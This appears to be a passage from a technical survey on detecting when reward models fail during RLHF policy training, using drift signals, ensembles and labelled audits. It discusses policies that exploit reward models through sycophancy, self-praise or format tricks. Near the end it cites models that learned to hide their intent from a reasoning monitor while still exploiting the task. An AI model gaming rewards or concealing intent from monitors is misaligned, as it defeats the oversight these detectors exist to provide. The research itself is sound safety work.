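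The method worked well on several real shifts. With a small language model that predicted the ratings of Amazon reviews, its estimates for new data were off by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for averaging the confidence after temperature scaling. In detecting toxic comments, its error was 7.1 points, compared with 11.0 for averaging. It did much worse on photographs containing new kinds of objects within known categories, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog. Even in its best version, its average errors ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets of such photographs.

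Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Estimating it is possible only if the old labelled data, the new unlabelled data and some assumption about the shift together determine the labels on the new data. Their method assumes that the share of examples below its confidence threshold still matches the error rate after the shift. They construct a simple case in which a classifier relies on one trustworthy feature and one misleading one, and the trustworthy feature covers a narrower range in the new data. The assumption then fails, and the method overestimates accuracy.

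A more basic problem for reward models is that the estimate depends only on the distribution of confidence. In the invented table, that distribution is the same for both sets of pairs, so the method would estimate 72.9% for the later policy when the true figure is 63.6%. LeVine and colleagues' results suggest that small shifts can come close to this case.

Optimisation can increase the error in the estimated accuracy. When a policy learns to exploit the reward model, the score gaps between its responses and the starting model's become wide, so more pairs exceed the threshold and the estimate rises. A falling estimate is a good reason to collect labels, but a steady or rising one is not evidence that the reward model still works.

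### Reward models built for calibration

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), which treats calibration as a goal in its own right, computed the expected calibration error (ECE) of reward models on RewardBench 2, where models pick the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a developer can't choose a calibrated model from the leaderboard alone. The benchmark's responses are fixed, so this result doesn't show how calibration changes as a policy trains.

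*CHARM* (2025) addresses reward models that systematically overvalue particular language models. It compares the win rates implied by a reward model's scores with those implied by the language models' Chatbot Arena ratings, then adjusts the reward model to bring the two closer. The improvement extended to two language models not used in the adjustment. The method suits finished chatbots with thousands of human votes, but a policy halfway through training has no such rating and may exploit the reward model in ways that don't resemble anything a finished chatbot does.

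Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a judge's calibration on a policy's own responses throughout reinforcement learning. Their company, FuturixAI, built the 26-billion-parameter judge, which reads a problem and a solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They calibrated it once with Platt scaling, on 1,024 labelled responses from four other language models, and then froze it. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it for 100 steps on mathematics problems. They used the correct answers only to check the judge.

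Over 25,600 responses, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.4%. In a separate run, an ordinary judge built on the same language model had an ECE of 14.1%. The new judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to inflate it. The policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with rewards from the answer key (76.9%). These results are the strongest evidence so far that calibration can survive policy training, but they come from a short run on questions with definite answers, which give a policy less room to earn high rewards without being right than open-ended writing does.

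Whether calibration itself helped is less certain. The policy trained against the ordinary judge reached 75.5%, and the difference of 1.3 points is within the noise. In 57% of the groups of eight responses used for training, the answers were either all correct or all wrong, so better probabilities could make little difference.

The calibration also broke down on harder problems. On a set that the starting model mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The two Platt parameters had been fitted to problems of mixed difficulty and didn't suit this harder set. The judge was overconfident on code too, in a separate test on fixed responses. When its raw probability exceeded 90%, only 74% of the programs were correct. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled programs lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on code from 14.2% to 9.0%.

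## Detecting drift without new labels

Labelling responses from every checkpoint of a training run would be slow and expensive, so developers want warning signals they can compute without new human labels. One is the reward model's average confidence, but this can stay high while accuracy falls. Others measure how much the policy's responses differ from those in the reward model's training data, or how much several reward models' scores for the same response vary.

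To turn a signal into an alarm, a developer computes it on held-out responses from the starting model and picks a threshold that few of them cross. The share that do cross it is the false-alarm rate. The detection rate, which is the share of problem responses that cross the threshold, is much harder to estimate because it requires examples of a problem the developer may not know about yet.

Two hypothetical policies help compare the signals. One begins every response with a polite greeting that the starting model uses in 0.1% of its responses. The other adds a paragraph of self-praise to half of its responses, compared with 0.1% for the starting model. Neither policy changes anything else. A good signal would flag the self-praise but not the greeting.

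### KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence is the cheapest signal, because a developer who applies a KL penalty already has the probabilities it requires. The estimate is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy, and the alarm goes off when it passes a chosen limit. For the greeting policy, the divergence is $\log(1/0.001)\approx6.9$ nats. For the self-praising policy, it is

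$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.001}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.999}\approx2.8\text{ nats}.$$

A limit of 5 nats would stop the harmless policy and let the harmful one continue.

Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of reward hacking that KL divergence adds up all changes in token probabilities, regardless of their effect on meaning, so a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with little increase in KL. They class KL tracking as a way to catch large, global changes, such as a policy collapsing into gibberish.

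Longer responses raise the policy's total KL divergence from the starting model. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, the total is 4 nats for 200-token responses and 8 nats for 400-token ones. If the total doubles, a developer can't tell from that number alone whether the policy's style has changed or its responses have just become longer.

A KL estimate based on sampled responses can miss rare exploits entirely. A policy that raises an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% has a true KL divergence of 0.15 nats. But a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no such event, in which case the estimate is about −0.01.

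Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the starting model usually didn't write the reward model's training data, a mismatch that KL divergence from the starting model doesn't measure.

### A classifier trained to tell old responses from new

A developer can compare the policy's responses with the reward model's training data using a classifier two-sample test, which requires only text. The developer collects equal numbers of old responses from the training data and new ones from the policy, trains a classifier on half of them to tell old from new, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If both sets come from the same source, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 1,000 held-out responses, accuracy would exceed 53.7% by chance only 1% of the time, so a higher figure is good evidence of a change.

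The best accuracy that any classifier can reach is

$$\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0)=\frac12\sum_y\big|\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_0(y\mid x)\big|.$$

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same set of responses. It is 0.999 for the greeting policy and 0.499 for the self-praising one, so the classifier's best possible accuracies are 99.95% and 75%. The classifier would detect both changes, but the harmless greeting would look like the larger one, as it did with KL.

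For the policy with 1% rare exploits, the best possible accuracy is 50.5%. With accuracy alone, detecting an excess over chance this small 90% of the time would take about 130,000 held-out responses.

With ordinary policies the test has the opposite problem, because it is likely to signal drift within a few training updates and then continue to do so permanently. Best-of-2 selection is about the mildest form of optimisation and usually improves quality, yet 75% of its winners come from the half of the starting model's responses that the reward model scores higher. A classifier that had learned the reward model's ranking could therefore distinguish these winners from the starting model's responses with 62.5% accuracy.

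One remedy is to look for sudden jumps in the difference between a policy's actions and those of a trusted baseline. Wang and colleagues' survey describes a detector that does this, Polynomaly, by Pan and colleagues. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals $\log 2$ minus the lowest average log loss that a classifier could reach when telling the two sources apart in an equal mix. If a policy's behavior worsens gradually, the divergence might never jump.

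The classifier is more useful for finding out what changed. A developer can read the responses it most confidently labels as new, and would notice that many end in self-praise. When trained on equal numbers of old and new responses, an ideal classifier gives odds that a response is new equal to the density ratio, so developers can estimate the ratio even for public datasets whose original models are unavailable.

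### The energy score

LeVine and colleagues adapted a detector from image classification that needs only the reward model's two scores for a pair:

$$E=-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

The energy score is meant to be higher for unfamiliar text. It was chosen because it doesn't require a reward model's internal states or training data, which many developers can't access. In the random-word experiment, it also detected changes better than the reward model's confidence did.

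They tested it on the machine-translated posts and summaries described earlier. As before, an AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

| What was translated | AUROC | False alarms when the threshold catches 95% of translated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Posts only | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

A random detector would have a false-alarm rate of 95% in the last column, so the energy score carries some information. But if 100 of 1,000 pairs had translated summaries, the energy score would flag 95 of them and also 643 of the 900 ordinary pairs, so only 13% of the flagged pairs would have translated summaries.

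Detection improved as LeVine and colleagues garbled the text more heavily. The score therefore detects small shifts least well, and the same reward model was also most overconfident on those shifts.

Policy training creates a worse problem. Let $r_{\max}$ be the higher of the two scores and $\Delta$ the gap between them. The formula can then be rewritten as

$$E=-r_{\max}-\log\big(1+e^{-|\Delta|}\big).$$

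The last term always lies between 0 and 0.69, so the energy is close to the negative of the higher score. A pair with scores of 1 and 0 has an energy of −1.31. If the policy learns to exploit the reward model and its responses score 6 and 5, the energy falls to −6.31, which makes the pair look more familiar than the ordinary one. As training raises the scores, the method becomes less likely to flag a pair as unfamiliar.

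A high class score from an image classifier suggests that the input resembles the training examples of that class, whereas a high score from a reward model only means that people should like the response. Reward scores also have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt $x$, and adding a constant $c(x)$ to both responses' scores lowers the energy by $c(x)$. Some differences in energy between prompts may therefore be unrelated to familiarity.

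A developer could add a second alarm for unusually low energy. It would catch the exploited pair but also flag excellent responses. LeVine and colleagues tested neither alarm on a trained policy.

### Outliers in the reward model's internal space

A reward model's internal states hold much more information than its final score. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model whose internal states would help to reveal exploitation. It first compresses the prompt and response into a short vector $s$, typically of 128 numbers, and then computes the score from this vector alone. Training minimises

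$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\beta\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid x,y_w)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid x,y_l)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big],$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and the other response, and $q$ is the normal distribution from which the model draws the vector. The KL terms, weighted by $\beta$, penalise any information in the vector. Training therefore tends to keep only what helps to predict preferences, a design called an information bottleneck.

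In a follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested InfoRM, the reward model with the bottleneck, on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs stayed within 0.3 percentage points of an ordinary reward model's. The policy can also train against an ordinary reward model while a separate InfoRM model serves as the monitor.

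**The cluster separation index.** The 2024 version groups the policy's responses into clusters $C_i$ by their internal vectors. It then measures the distance $d_i$ from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting model:

$$\mathrm{CSI}=\sum_i |C_i|\,d_i.$$

The index is 100 if 1,000 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, and it rises to 590 if 100 of them move to a cluster at a distance of 5. When Miao and colleagues trained a policy against an ordinary reward model on helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

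The stopping rule ends training when the index changes between checks by more than ten times its average earlier change. If the index usually moves by 20, a jump of 250 triggers the rule, but a steady rise of 20 per check never does, however long it lasts.

The index can also miss a flaw that the starting model already had. A comparison set of 1,000 responses from the starting model has a 63% chance of including at least one with the self-praising paragraph. The policy's self-praising responses could then form a cluster close to that response, and the index would barely change.

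**The Mahalanobis distance.** The 2025 version measures how far a response lies from the starting model's whole distribution, using the average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of its vectors:

$$D_M(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

The matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that differs from the average by half a unit has a distance of 0.5 if the difference is on the first feature and 5 if it is on the second. In Miao and colleagues' comparison on one dataset, this measure clearly separated exploited responses from normal ones, while Euclidean and cosine distance did not.

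If the starting model's vectors follow a normal distribution in $K$ dimensions, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. The p-value of a response is the probability that a response from the starting model would lie at least as far out:

$$p_i=1-F_{\chi^2_K}\big(D_M(s_i)^2\big).$$

The alarm uses the share of responses with a p-value below some threshold $\alpha$, which the paper calls the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP):

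$$\mathrm{MOP}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbf 1[p_i<\alpha].$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, the test flags about 10 of every 1,000 normal responses by chance. The count would rarely exceed 20 unless the policy had changed. If it reaches 60, about 50 of the flagged responses are probably outliers caused by a change in the policy.

The 1% false-alarm rate holds only if the vectors are close to normally distributed. To bring them closer, Miao and colleagues discard the starting model's most distant responses before running the test. This makes the baseline look less spread out than it is, which can push the false-alarm rate above 1%. They also apply a transformation that makes exploited responses stand out more. Running the finished test on fresh responses from the starting model would measure the actual rate.

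Measuring many features at once can also hide a change in one of them. With 128 independent features, the squared distance of a normal response averages 128, and the 1% threshold is about 168. A policy that shifts a single feature by 3 standard deviations adds only 9 to the average. The share of flagged responses rises from 1% to about 4%, although the change would be obvious in a plot of that feature alone.

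In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the share of outliers stayed low early in policy training and later rose sharply. Responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting model's responses, while the policy's normal responses stayed close to the starting model's. This held for all four language models and 15 sets of prompts.

GPT-4 labeled which responses were exploited, using instructions that listed three faults: severe repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. The experiments are therefore evidence that the detector catches these fairly conspicuous failures. They are much weaker evidence that it catches a fluent, relevant answer that flatters the user or states a falsehood confidently, because GPT-4 was not instructed to mark such answers as exploited.

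The method also requires the InfoRM reward model. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in the internal states of ordinary reward models were more scattered and often unrelated to exploitation. A developer can't assume that the InfoRM results apply to Mahalanobis distances computed in an ordinary reward model.

### Prediction error on unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure familiarity by training a second, smaller network. It learns to reproduce one of the reward model's internal layers on typical responses. It should do this well on text like its training data and badly on anything else, so its error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity:

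$$\alpha(x,y)=\big\|P_\theta(x,y)-T(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $T$ is the reward model's internal state and $P_\theta$ is the small network's prediction. Training needs prompts and sampled responses but no preference labels.

To use this as an alarm, a developer would record the error on held-out familiar responses and flag anything above, say, the 99th percentile. Yu and colleagues used it as a penalty in best-of-n selection instead, choosing the response with the highest value of

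$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\alpha(x,y).$$

They sampled responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the small network on those for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested the method on new GSM8K problems and on two harder benchmarks not used in training. Each table cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Prediction error alone |
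|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best, which mainly shows how badly this reward model judged those problems.

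The choice of target mattered. When the small network learned to reproduce a random network instead of the reward model, the best accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9%. A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's internal states more accurately but selected slightly worse responses. Yu and colleagues think it also reproduced the states for unfamiliar responses, which would make those responses harder to detect.

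In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer lacked the final line that the instructions required, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the penalty favoring the usual format, which happens to accompany correct answers on this benchmark.

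A harmless new format would also raise the prediction error, so the greeting policy could set off a false alarm. The alarm would miss familiar kinds of mistakes because they wouldn't raise the error. The experiments measured how well the penalty selects answers from a fixed model, so they don't show how often an alarm based on it would catch a drifting policy.

### Disagreement between reward models

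Several reward models can agree on familiar text and disagree on new text, where the training data did not settle what the score should be. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models and combined their scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ in three ways:

$$\bar r=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad r_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{var}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

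The last formula subtracts a penalty for disagreement. The table applies the formulas to three invented responses, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Overrated by one member | 6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Overrated by all | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

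Ranking by the mean puts the second response above the sound one, while the other two rules put the sound one first. None of the three rules corrects the score of the third response, because the ensemble members agree on it. To use the variance as an alarm, a developer would track it and compare it with its usual level on the starting model's responses.

Reward models' scores need a common zero point before their variance can measure disagreement. Suppose two reward models both score response A 1 point above response B, but one gives A a 2 and the other gives it a 5. Their comparisons are identical, yet the variance of A's scores is 2.25. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of responses towards zero.

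Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and smaller reward models of up to 1.3 billion. In one set of experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels. The ensemble members differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data.

In best-of-n selection with 44-million-parameter reward models and n up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. Quality never declined under the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

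In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was significantly worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied whether ensemble members make different mistakes. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out familiar pairs, all 25 had nearly the same accuracy. At the largest size, average accuracy on summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

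The similarity disappeared on selected responses. Two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different responses out of the same 16 more than half the time. When one reward model scored a response highest, others from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate it, while those from different runs scored it significantly lower. Larger models showed the same gap.

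Fine-tuned copies of one language model likely learn to predict the labels from the same cues because they start with the same internal features. If the original model represents fluency and length clearly but factual accuracy poorly, fluency and length will be the easiest cues for every copy to use. Training the copies on the same data in a different order does little to change this.

A simple formula gives the cost of shared errors. Suppose each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. For $k$ members,

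$$\text{error variance of the mean}=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big),\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

where disagreement is the usual sample variance of the scores. With five members and a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes only 8% of the error variance, and the disagreement is only a tenth of the variance of a single member's error. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging removes 56%, and the disagreement rises to seven tenths.

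Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked agreement between reward models during policy training on the summarisation task. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per post and compared how the reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. This is direct evidence that disagreement rises as a policy drifts. However, part of the fall could have a harmless cause. If a policy's five summaries become more alike, they differ less in quality, so small errors change their ranking more easily.

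Reward model ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs led to better policies than ensembles from a single run, but they still failed when all members had learned the same bias from the preference data. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for general summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats. In one case, every member gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Low disagreement between members would wrongly suggest that the scores for such responses were reliable.

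### Cheaper ensembles and newer signals

Pretraining several language models is far too expensive for most developers, so researchers have since looked for ensembles that need less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three small scoring layers on one shared language model. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this led to less overoptimisation than a single scoring layer. But the ensemble members share nearly all their internal features, so their errors are likely to be highly correlated.

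*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other options. One study found that ensembles built with LoRA, which gives each member its own small set of added weights, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differ only in the scoring layer. Another method averages the weights of several reward models into one. The merged model scores unfamiliar text more reliably and takes no more compute to run than a single model, but it produces only one score, so the developer can't use disagreement between models to detect drift.

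An April 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues describes several newer detectors that do more than measure unfamiliarity. Evaluator Stress Tests, by Shihab and colleagues, make controlled edits to the policy's responses during training. Some edits change only the formatting, and others damage the content. If removing the bullet points from an answer lowers its score by 1.5 points but removing a key fact lowers it by only 0.1, the reward model is mostly rewarding format, and the test flags the checkpoint. This comes closer to detecting harm than a distance measure does, but it covers only the kinds of edit that someone thought to include.

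Adversarial Reward Auditing, by Beigi and colleagues, trains another network to detect exploitation from the reward model's last internal layer. This network can flag responses whose scores look normal, but it may miss kinds of exploitation it was not trained on.

The policy's internal states can also signal drift. Miao and colleagues found that as reward hacking sets in, the summed absolute values of the policy's final-layer states drop sharply relative to the starting model's. They link this drop, which they call energy loss, to the policy using the prompt less and relying on a template. Energy loss is unrelated to the energy score. It needs no extra network, so a developer can compute it throughout training. It would probably miss exploits that still depend closely on the prompt, such as agreeing with whatever the user says.

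Developers can also subtract most of these signals from the reward, as Coste and colleagues did with variance. The survey warns that this gives the policy an incentive to lower the signal without fixing the problem. It cites an experiment in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intent while still exploiting the task. If developers keep at least one signal out of the reward, the policy has no direct incentive to defeat that signal.

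### Comparing the signals and their timing

| Signal | What raises the alarm | What it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Total change in probability passes a limit | Rare exploits, and whether a change is harmful | Cheap and widely used, but safe limits vary |
| Classifier test | Held-out accuracy clearly above 50% | Rare exploits, and whether a change is harmful | Sound statistics, but it detects even mild optimisation |
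| Energy score | Both scores unusually low | Exploits that score highly | LeVine and colleagues: AUROC of 72.8% on translated summaries |
| InfoRM outliers | Many responses far from the starting model's | Exploits with familiar internal states, and small shifts in one feature | Miao and colleagues: four language models and 15 prompt sets, with GPT-4's labels |
| Prediction error | A small network fails to reproduce the reward model's internal state | Familiar mistakes | Yu and colleagues: better best-of-n selection, with no policy training |
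| Ensemble disagreement | Scores spread more widely than on familiar text | Errors that all members share | Eisenstein and colleagues: agreement falls during policy training |
| Stress tests | Score depends more on format than on content | Exploits outside the chosen edits | Described in Wang and colleagues' survey |

A drift alarm is most useful if it comes before output quality falls much. To measure its lead time, researchers would record the training steps at which the alarm first goes off and human judges first see a decline. If the alarm comes at step 650 and the decline begins at step 900, the developer has 250 steps to react. If the decline begins at step 500 instead, the alarm is late. The test should also include runs with no decline, to count false alarms.

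None of these experiments reports such a lead time, though the InfoRM work comes closest. In 2024, Miao and colleagues showed that jumps in the cluster separation index coincided with the appearance of outliers, which does not establish that the jumps precede a loss of quality. They also acknowledge that their monitoring "exhibits some latency". In 2025, they stopped training when the share of outliers signalled trouble, and GPT-4 judged the resulting policies better than those from full runs with an ordinary reward model, with or without a KL penalty. The alarm therefore came early enough to save some quality on the two prompt sets tested, but it is unknown how many steps of warning it gave.

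## Detecting lost accuracy with fresh labels and independent judges

The most direct way to check whether a reward model still works is to compare its preferences with new human labels. The developer has the current policy write two responses to each of a few hundred prompts, collects a human label for every pair, and compares the reward model's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on pairs from the starting model. A harmless change, such as a new greeting in every response, won't lower this accuracy, so this check avoids the main weakness of drift signals.

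*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes such an audit, with labels from a gold reward model instead of people. The researchers ran PPO three times and paired the policies' responses with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. When the reward model's training data supported every token choice in the responses, its accuracy was 72% to 76%, about the same as on the test set. On pairs with unsupported responses, its accuracy was 58% to 62%. About 65 labels would be enough to detect a drop this large if all the audited pairs had unsupported responses.

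### How many labels an audit needs

Smaller falls take many more labels. LeVine and colleagues' reward model went from 72.3% accuracy to 65.7% when they translated the summaries. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of noticing the same fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. With $p_0=0.723$ and $p_1=0.657$, the number of pairs is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2\approx 296.$$

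A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5% and 0.842 with probability 20%. With 300 pairs, the alarm goes off if the reward model ranks fewer than 204 of them (68%) in the same order as the labels. Detecting a fall in accuracy half as large would take about 1,160 pairs. The formula treats the baseline accuracy as known. If the developer has to estimate it from a new sample of the same size, the audit needs about 610 pairs from each source.

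These accuracies already include the usual disagreement among labellers. If hurried labellers also pick the wrong response at random in a share $e$ of pairs, an accuracy of $p$ becomes $e+(1-2e)p$, and the fall in accuracy is multiplied by $1-2e$. The audit then needs about 500 pairs with 10% extra errors and 1,360 with 25%. Having three people label each pair and taking the majority would reduce a 25% error rate to 16%, if their errors are independent. The audit would then need about 690 pairs but 2,080 labels, compared with 1,360 labels when one person labels each pair.

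Accuracy can also fall because the policy's responses have become closer in quality. To check for this, the developer can have two people label some of the pairs from each source. If every labeller picks the better response with probability $c$, two labellers agree with probability $c^2+(1-c)^2$. If agreement falls from 73% to 66%, $c$ falls from about 84% to 78%, and so does the accuracy of a perfect reward model. A fall of 6 points would therefore be no reason to distrust a reward model.

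### Checking at every checkpoint

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single audit. A developer who audits 20 checkpoints with fresh pairs each time has a $1-0.95^{20}=64\%$ chance of at least one false alarm. Pooling all the labels collected so far lowers this chance, but it stays above 5%. Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers test the results repeatedly as patients enrol. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, repeated 5% tests on accumulating data give a false positive 19% of the time after 10 tests, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 100 repeated tests and got 37.6%, compared with about 2% for a test designed for continuous checking.

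Dividing the 5% equally among 20 audits keeps the total within 5%, but each audit then needs about 630 pairs, or 12,600 for the whole run.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a cheaper solution. Their alarm goes off at the first check where

$$L_t>U_0+\varepsilon.$$

Let $U_0$ be an upper confidence bound on the reward model's error rate on the starting model's pairs, and let $\varepsilon$ be the increase the developer will tolerate. $L_t$ is a lower confidence bound on the reward model's average error rate over all policy pairs labelled so far. $L_t$ has to hold at every sample size at once, with a probability such as 97.5%, whereas an ordinary confidence bound holds at one sample size chosen in advance. If $U_0$ also holds with 97.5% probability, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%,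 however often the developer checks.

Betting gives a simple test of this kind. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it after each labelled pair, multiplying it by $0.343/0.277\approx1.24$ if the reward model was wrong and by $0.657/0.723\approx0.91$ if it was right. If the error rate is still 27.7%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

$$0.277\times\frac{0.343}{0.277}+0.723\times\frac{0.657}{0.723}=1.$$

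The bet is then fair, so by Ville's inequality the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the error rate has risen to 34.3%, the logarithm of the stake grows by 0.0104 per pair on average, so it reaches $\log 20$ after about 290 pairs. The single audit needs about as many pairs, but the developer can now check after every label. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) develops betting-based tests for changes whose form is unknown in advance.

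The stake shrinks while the reward model remains accurate. After 1,000 pairs at 72.3% accuracy, the stake has typically fallen to about 0.00005, and detecting a later drop in accuracy would take more than 1,200 further labeled pairs. One remedy is to split the stake into 20 equal parts and start betting a new part at each of 20 checkpoints. The false-alarm guarantee still applies to the total. A part that starts when accuracy drops must grow 400-fold to trigger the alarm by itself, which takes about 575 pairs.

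Podkopaev and Ramdas's own bound reacts slowly for a similar reason. It averages over the whole run, so if accuracy drops by 6.6 points after 1,000 pairs, the average error rate is only 3.3 points higher after another 1,000. As an alternative, they describe starting a separate test at every time point. This catches late changes sooner but guarantees only that false alarms come on average no more than once every $1/\delta$ time points, where $\delta$ is each test's error probability.

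The tolerance also increases the number of labels needed. In one of their simulations, a baseline of 1,000 examples put $U_0$ about 2.5 points above the estimated error rate. Adding a tolerance of 2 points would leave only 2.1 of the 6.6 points as evidence, and a betting test would then need over 3,000 labels. A large baseline sample therefore saves labels during the run.

### Stretching human labels with a judge

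Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add cheap labels from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

$$\hat R=\underbrace{\text{error rate by the judge's labels}}_{\text{many pairs}}+\underbrace{\text{human error rate}-\text{judge's error rate}}_{\text{a few pairs with both labels}}.$$

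Suppose the judge finds reward model errors in 20% of a large set of pairs. In a smaller set labeled by both people and the judge, people find errors in 32% and the judge finds them in 22%. The estimated error rate is then $20+32-22=30\%$. The human labels correct the judge's bias, so a poor judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't invalidate it.

In a test on a small language model that answered questions, each step provided one true label and 15 judged answers. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. True labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, and the combined method did so at about step 500, or at step 450 with the best judge, GPT-4.1. The improvement is modest. The default settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than most developers would want.

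### Sampling the highest-scored responses

Overall accuracy can stay steady while the reward model becomes less accurate on the responses it scores highest. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show why this matters. They assume that the quality of the starting model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that training gives a response with score $u$ a weight of $e^{u/\beta}$.

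Under these assumptions, two reward models can have the same overall accuracy and produce the same early progress, yet lead to very different quality under strong optimisation. Suppose one reverses the order of the better half of responses, the other reverses the worse half, and both rank everything else correctly. Both are 75% accurate, because each misorders only pairs that fall entirely within the half it reverses. Under light optimisation, both improve the policy at three quarters of the rate of a perfect reward model. Under strong optimisation, quality approaches the maximum of 1 with the model that reverses the worse half, but falls back to the starting average of 0.5 with the model that reverses the better half.

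*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) makes a related criticism of comparing average scores from a reward model and a gold model, because averages hide disagreement among high scores. The paper instead compares the full score distributions every 300 training steps.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to detect errors concentrated among the highest-scoring pairs. Suppose accuracy falls from 72.3% to 50% in the 5% of pairs with the highest scores and stays the same elsewhere. Overall accuracy drops by only 1.1 points, and detecting that drop takes about 10,000 random pairs. About 30 pairs drawn only from the top 5% would reveal the problem. Since raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, the developer should define the top group by a response's rank among several responses to the same prompt.

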